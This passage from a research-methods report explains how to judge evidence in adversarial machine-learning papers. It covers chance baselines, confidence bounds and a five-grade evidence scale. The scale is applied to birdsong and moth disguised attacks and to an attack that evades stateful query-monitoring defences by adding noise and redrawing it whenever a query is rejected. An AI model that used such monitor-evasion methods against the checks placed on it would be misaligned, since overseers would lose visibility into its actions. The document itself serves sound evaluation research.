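A victim model can give the attacker's label by accident. Suppose there are K labels, the attacker never targets the correct one, and the victim mislabels a share e of the altered inputs, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. The victim then gives the attacker's label with probability

e / (K − 1)

A random error therefore hits the target one time in 8 with nine labels, and one time in 29 with thirty.

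When Abdullah and colleagues enlarged their recogniser's vocabulary from nine words to thirty, targeted transfer fell from 42% to 19%. Even if every example caused an error, random errors would hit the target at most 12.5% of the time with nine words and 3.4% with thirty. Transfer therefore rose from about 3.4 times chance to about 5.5 times, although it fell from about 30 percentage points above chance to about 16. Readers need both the raw rate and the chance rate to make these comparisons.

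A recogniser is more likely to confuse words that sound alike, so reshuffling the targets gives a better baseline than assuming that errors are evenly spread. The researcher measures how often an output matches a target assigned to a different example with the same correct label.

### What zero successes can rule out

If the true success rate is p, the probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 3%, so after zero successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

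That may be far from safe. An attacker with 50 independent attempts at 3% each succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.1%, and it would take roughly 2,900 attempts without a success to show that. These numbers apply only if the attempts are independent, so 100 files saved during one search do not count as 100 attempts.

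Claims that two domains are equally vulnerable need large samples too. Suppose 40 of 100 image examples transfer and 30 of 100 speech examples do. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so these results are consistent with either no gap or a large one. If the true rates were 40% and 30%, a researcher would need about 350 independent examples in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

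Unreported failures distort these calculations. If a team tests 20 versions of a port that has no real effect, each at the usual 5% significance level, the probability that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers who see only that version cannot know about the other 19.

### Exact and partial matches

When the output is a sentence, exact-match and word-level success rates measure different things. Suppose two attacks are each tested on 100 target phrases of five words. The first gets every word right in 40 cases and no words right in the other 60. The second gets two words right every time. Both have a word-level success rate of 40%, but their exact-match rates are 40% and 0%.

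The first attack is far more useful to someone who needs a particular command. The second still shows that the attacker controls part of the transcript, which an exact-match score would not reflect. Partial scores also need a baseline, and the simplest is how well the original transcript scores against the attacker's target.

### Five grades of evidence

Existing guidelines ask for little evidence from a second domain. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* tells researchers to state explicitly if a defence works only on images, and otherwise suggests a brief look at another domain. This advice is in the part of the checklist that applies to fewer evaluations, and the paper warns against following any of the checklist mechanically. Evertz and colleagues are stricter about generalising between language models, but their advice doesn't cover new kinds of input.

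Neither source offers a way to compare a passing remark about audio with a large audio experiment. The scale below is this report's own proposal, not an established standard.

| Grade | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | A statement that the method would work in the new domain | Whether there is any reason to believe it |
| 2. Argued from components | A plausible counterpart in the new domain for each part of the method | Whether the parts work together |
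| 3. Shown once in a second domain | A working version on at least one model there | Whether the result depends on that model, target or budget |
| 4. Shown across models in several domains with matched controls | Tests on different model families, with noise and an established attack for comparison | Why the method works, and where it would stop working |
| 5. Explained by a mechanism that predicted a new case | Grade 4 evidence, plus a correct prediction made before the experiment | How far the explanation extends |

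Grades apply to individual claims, so one paper can contain claims with different grades. A claim gets the highest grade whose requirements it fully meets. For grade 5, it matters whether the explanation came before the results, because an explanation devised afterward can usually be made to fit them.

The same scale applies to claims that a method does *not* carry over. Cisse and colleagues had difficulty with targeted speech attacks, but this was only grade 3 evidence that such attacks are hard, and Carlini and Wagner's success soon outweighed it.

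### Grading a claim: from moths to birdsong

Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, disguised adversarial changes as ordinary objects. A driver might ignore a moth on a stop sign but notice a patch of strange colours. They trained one network to produce moths and another, the discriminator, to distinguish those moths from photographs of real ones. The first network minimises the average of

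log(1 − D(G(z))) + α · L(A(G(z), x, θ), t)

Here G(z) is a moth made from random numbers z, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the moth is real, and A places the moth in picture x at position and angle θ. L is the victim model's loss for the target label t, and α sets the balance between realism and fooling the victim.

The method also looks for a good place to put the moth. The gradient is almost no help, because a tiny shift leaves the picture nearly unchanged, so the researchers tried random positions and gradually concentrated on those with the lowest loss.

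They tested 50 combinations of picture and target label on an ImageNet classifier. Success meant finding 100 adversarial examples within 50,000 steps. The method succeeded in 49 cases with moths 128 pixels wide, which covered about 18% of the picture, but in five with moths 32 pixels wide, which covered about 1%. Without the position search, it succeeded in none of the 32-pixel cases.

The audio test used a sound-generating network trained on bird recordings. The artificial birdsong was added to one clip of someone saying "yes" and one of someone saying "no". A classifier with 12 possible labels then labelled both clips "stop". All 25 listeners wrote down the original words. Six mentioned birds, but nobody found the clips suspicious.

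The claim that disguised sounds can fool a speech-command classifier gets grade 3. The listening test is a strength. None of the 25 listeners recognised the target word, although the true rate could still be about 11%. The attack itself has much less support, because it used one classifier, two clips and one target, and Yakura and colleagues give no success rate. They could have compared it with an earlier attack they cite, which succeeded 87% of the time on the same classifier. They also didn't test real birdsong at the same volume, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the search and how much from covering the word with another sound.

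The claim that the *whole* method carries over gets only grade 2. Yakura and colleagues suggest choosing when the birdsong begins, which would be the counterpart of choosing the moth's position, but leave this to future work. On images, none of the small moths would have worked without the position search.

They also suggest that such sounds could control assistants like Siri without people noticing. That claim gets grade 1 because a classifier with 12 labels is a poor substitute for a full voice assistant.

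To reach grade 4, the audio version would need to work on several kinds of classifier and recogniser, with randomly chosen targets. The tests should include real birdsong and random noise at the same volume, and compare the attack with and without the timing search.

### Grading a claim: evading query monitors

An attacker without access to a model's parameters often sends the model many nearly identical inputs to see how the output changes. Some defences keep a record of past queries and reject any new one that is too similar. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* describes an attack that uses these rejections to evade the defence. On images, the attack first looks for the smallest amount of random noise that keeps rejections rare. It then sends queries with that much noise and draws new noise whenever the defence rejects one.

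The image experiments are extensive. Against the Blacklight defence, the standard versions of six attacks never succeeded on CIFAR-10, while the adapted versions succeeded 81–99% of the time. Each figure comes from 100 images, and a repeat with 1,000 images changed no figure by more than four percentage points. Success rates on ImageNet varied more, from 38% to 100%.

The researchers also attacked a malware detector that arranges a program's bytes in a grid and processes the grid much like an image. Adaptation raised the success rate of two of the six attacks from 0% to 100%, but raised SurFree's only from 91% to 98%. If the paper had reported only the adapted results, readers would have credited the new method with all of SurFree's success. The paper also counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within a numerical limit, which doesn't guarantee that the altered program would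 still run.

For text, the researchers varied the number of edits instead of the amount of noise, adding or removing words and spaces until a query was different enough to avoid rejection. This preliminary version succeeded 78% of the time and changed 20% of the words on average. They also tested TextFooler, an established attack that replaces words with synonyms, on 100 texts. It succeeded on all of them without the Blacklight defence and on none with it. If the 78% also comes from 100 texts, its 95% interval is about 69–86%.

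The claim that the approach can evade query monitoring on text gets grade 3. TextFooler's complete failure makes the result more informative than a success rate alone. But the new attack differs from TextFooler in how it avoids rejection and in the edits it makes, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. The test also lacks a control that makes the same number of random edits without using the defence's responses. Changing a fifth of the words (40 in a 200-word review) might confuse a classifier without a careful search.

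Calling the attack's texts *adversarial* means claiming that readers would still give the original answer. That claim gets only grade 2, because the researchers counted edits but reported no test with readers.

The broader claim, that the approach is probably relevant to other domains, also gets grade 3. The paper covers enough kinds of input for grade 4 (images, malware and text), but it tests only one classifier each for malware and text, and the text experiment lacks the control with random edits.

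Within images, the paper also contains the kind of evidence grade 5 requires. The researchers reasoned that their attack needs only the information in rejections, so it should also work against two defences combined. They then tested Blacklight combined with another defence, and the six attacks succeeded 63–95% of the time.

By the same reasoning, the attack should work much less often on text if the defence hid its rejections by returning random labels, unless the attacker could recognise the random answers. Researchers could record this prediction before testing it on several text classifiers.
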